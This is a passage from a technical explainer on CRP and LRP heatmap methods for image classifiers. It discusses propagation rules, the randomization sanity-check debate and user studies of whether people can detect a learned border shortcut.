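These results suggest that CRP heatmaps show roughly where a channel mattered better than they show what it responded to there. Two channels with relevance in different areas, such as a dog's eye and its back, should still get different heatmaps. But if their relevance is at the same positions, the heatmaps may have similar fine detail, even if one channel responds to colour and the other to an outline. A sharp contour in a conditional heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the channel detects contours. This similarity in fine detail should be strongest for channels in high layers, whose relevance passes through the most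 z+ layers on its way to the pixels. It should also affect the masks around reference examples, which CRP computes with the same rules.

A channel's score depends on the layers above it, not on those below. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, relevance has not yet passed through any z+ layer, so the z+ rule cannot distort the ranking there. In lower layers, the rule may make the rankings for different classes more alike. That would fit the lower sparseness and coverage of the mixed rules in the comparison by Dreyer and colleagues, although they didn't test this explanation.

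Sixt and colleagues used random patterns of relevance rather than single channels, so their figures don't show how much detail a particular CRP heatmap loses. Users can check for this loss by comparing the conditional heatmaps of several channels that are relevant at the same positions. If the heatmaps look nearly identical, only the reference examples can show how the channels differ.

### The basic rule and the gradient

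The basic LRP rule doesn't have this problem, because it matches activation times gradient in a ReLU network, as it did in the small worked example. The match follows layer by layer. Let g_j be the gradient of the output with respect to unit j, and suppose that the unit's relevance is

R_j = a_j g_j

An active ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so a_j = z_j. The basic rule then gives a unit i in the layer below

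R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) a_j g_j = a_i Σ_j w_ij g_j = a_i g_i

The sums run over the active units, and the last step is the ordinary rule for computing gradients. The equation holds at the output, where the gradient is 1, so it holds in every layer below.

LRP therefore adds little to a standard gradient formula when the only aim is to rank channels near the output. Dreyer and colleagues likewise found that the ε rule and input times gradient differed by no more than half a percentage point on any measure for VGG-16 and ResNet-18. But on EfficientNet-B0, whose activation function isn't a ReLU, the ε rule had a coverage of 71.3%, compared with 50.8% for input times gradient.

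Although the equivalence doesn't make the scores wrong, it means that for such networks CRP mainly adds conditional heatmaps and a way to choose reference examples, rather than a new measure of a channel's importance.

The z+ rule avoids the basic rule's noise but loses some of the information from the upper layers, so users have to choose between the two problems. Sixt and colleagues suggest letting positive and negative relevance influence each other during the backward pass, as in DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each activation with its value for a reference input. DeepLIFT was the only modified backward-pass method they tested that didn't lose information from the upper layers.

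### Randomization tests and the reply

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing heatmaps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and moving toward the input. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot explain what the network learned in those layers. Guided backpropagation failed this test, and Sixt and colleagues later found that several LRP rules failed it too.

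Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that the check is a poor way to rank methods. Most of them had helped to develop LRP. Their first argument concerns the usual measure of similarity between two heatmaps, A and B, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + k) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + k)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and k is a small constant. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so this factor is close to zero and the heatmaps count as very different. Random noise therefore passes the check almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain why gradient methods do well on it.

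Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate heatmap should keep some of its structure after randomization. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake will be irrelevant however the layers above them are randomized. Skip connections can preserve even more of the structure. When they randomized one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a heatmap that barely changed was correct.

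Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose a layer has two groups of units of equal size, and the activations in one are ten times those in the other. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

This argument defends the heatmaps against the check, but it also implies a limit on what they can show. If strongly activated areas tend to dominate a heatmap whatever the upper layers do, the heatmap partly shows where the network is active, even though CRP was meant to separate that activity from what the network uses to make its prediction.

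The researchers then compared the two kinds of test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 most relevant patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one). The gradient methods did better in the randomization check.

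Binder and colleagues accept randomization as a yes-or-no check of whether a heatmap depends on the trained weights. They also acknowledge that covering patches produces atypical images and that the results depend on the method of covering.

Their reply doesn't refute the proof by Sixt and colleagues. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a heatmap that marks this object will do well in the patch test even if it would look the same for any other class. Sixt and colleagues give this as one reason the problem went unnoticed for so long. CRP needs heatmaps that differ between channels within a single photograph, and neither randomization nor the patch test directly measures whether they do.

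### Deriving the rules from one principle

Some criticism of LRP concerns its foundations, because many different rules satisfy conservation. In November 2026, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* derived several of these rules from a single optimisation problem. The solution is the conserved flow of relevance that exactly matches a reference, which specifies how each unit should divide its relevance. Using only the positive contributions as the reference gives the z+ rule, and using the signed contributions gives the basic rule.

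The derivation shows the assumption behind each rule, but not which assumption is right. Every rule matches its own reference exactly, so choosing between them requires tests. On VGG-16, the rules conserved the output equally well but differed in faithfulness, localization and how strongly the heatmap depended on the class. The basic rule was also the least stable. Slight noise, with a standard deviation of 0.00001, changed its heatmap by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules.

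The same framework produced a rule that sets the share of relevance going to positive contributions separately for each unit, by dividing the unit's activation by the largest activation in its layer. A unit at 80% of the maximum would send 80% of its relevance to its positive contributions and 20% to its negative ones. This rule was the most faithful of those tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative. The z+ rule lost part of the output on that network, so a mixture of rules that suits VGG-16 may not suit newer networks. These comparisons tested pixel heatmaps, so the best rule for scoring channels could differ.

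### A test with 125 online workers

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people can use CRP explanations to spot a shortcut. They trained two VGG-16 networks, adding a thick black border to some or all of the training images. For one network, only images from 30 of the classes had the border, so it learned to use the border as evidence for those classes. For the other, every image had the border, so the border carried no information about the class. Participants looked at explanations of single predictions and judged whether the border had influenced each prediction.

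The researchers knew the right answers because they had cropped out the border and measured the effect. For the network that used the border, cropping lowered the class score by at least 20% in every selected image, and by 31% on average. For the other network, the score changed by less than 2%.

They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in September 2022. Each person saw 14 explanations from one of five methods, so every method had 25 participants. Besides LRP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, the comparison included SHAP, which estimates the importance of image regions by hiding them in different combinations. Participants also rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanations:

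| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax examples | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. CRP's lead over every other method was statistically significant. CRP users recognised 89% of the cases where the border mattered, but they blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it didn't, compared with 47% for Grad-CAM users.

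The comparison with LRP is the most informative because both methods used the same propagation rules, so the 24-point difference must come from what CRP adds to the ordinary heatmap. Participants in the CRP group saw the four most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer, each with its own heatmap, a masked version of the image, reference examples and a short label.

The labels make it hard to tell which of these additions helped. The researchers generated them with MILAN, a program that describes sets of images in words, and revised them where they thought necessary. No other group had any text. If a label mentioned a dark edge, participants could have answered correctly without interpreting the pictures. A version of the test without labels, or with labels written by people who didn't know about the border, would show how much the pictures contribute.

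Participants also knew which artifact to look for. In practice, the difficulty is often noticing a shortcut that nobody suspects, such as a faint watermark. The study shows that CRP can help people confirm a suspicion, but not that it helps them discover an unknown problem. The selected cases were also clear-cut, because the border had either a large effect or almost none. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that participants' prior knowledge and differences in technical training may have affected the results.

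Participants' impressions did not match their performance. Those who used integrated gradients were the most confident, although their answers were barely better than guessing. CRP led to the most accurate answers but got the lowest rating for clarity. The researchers suggest that the amount of information overwhelmed some people. Asking users which explanation they prefer could therefore favour a method that helps them less.

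### Later studies with readers and experts

Later studies of other concept-based methods address some of these weaknesses. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five candidates of the same class. They also used one or two words to describe each concept they recognised. The researchers compared these descriptions to see whether people understood a concept in the same way and whether they described different concepts differently. This design avoids relying on labels supplied by the researchers, but a concept that people name consistently may still have little influence on the prediction.

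*FaCT* (2025) isolates the effect of showing where a concept appears in an image. The study used 200 concepts from one network and two versions of each concept's ten example images, one with the relevant pixels highlighted and one without. No participant saw both versions for the same concept, and 38 people completed the survey. The same question applies to CRP's masked examples, which also show where a concept appears.

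The bird study in *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) is closer to how experts might use explanations in practice. People with experience in ornithology and birding ranked explanations by how useful they were for telling two species apart. Some explanations listed only concepts, and others also described relations between them. Two specialists from a Bavarian conservation association and a biologist trained in identifying birds helped prepare the material. Such experts can judge whether a marking distinguishes two species, which most online workers cannot.

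A network may identify a bird by a different marking from the one an expert would use, and the expert may then prefer an explanation that describes the bird correctly but the network incorrectly. A stricter test of CRP would give experts a network with a hidden fault, without telling them what to look for, and count how often they found the fault and how often they reported one that wasn't there.
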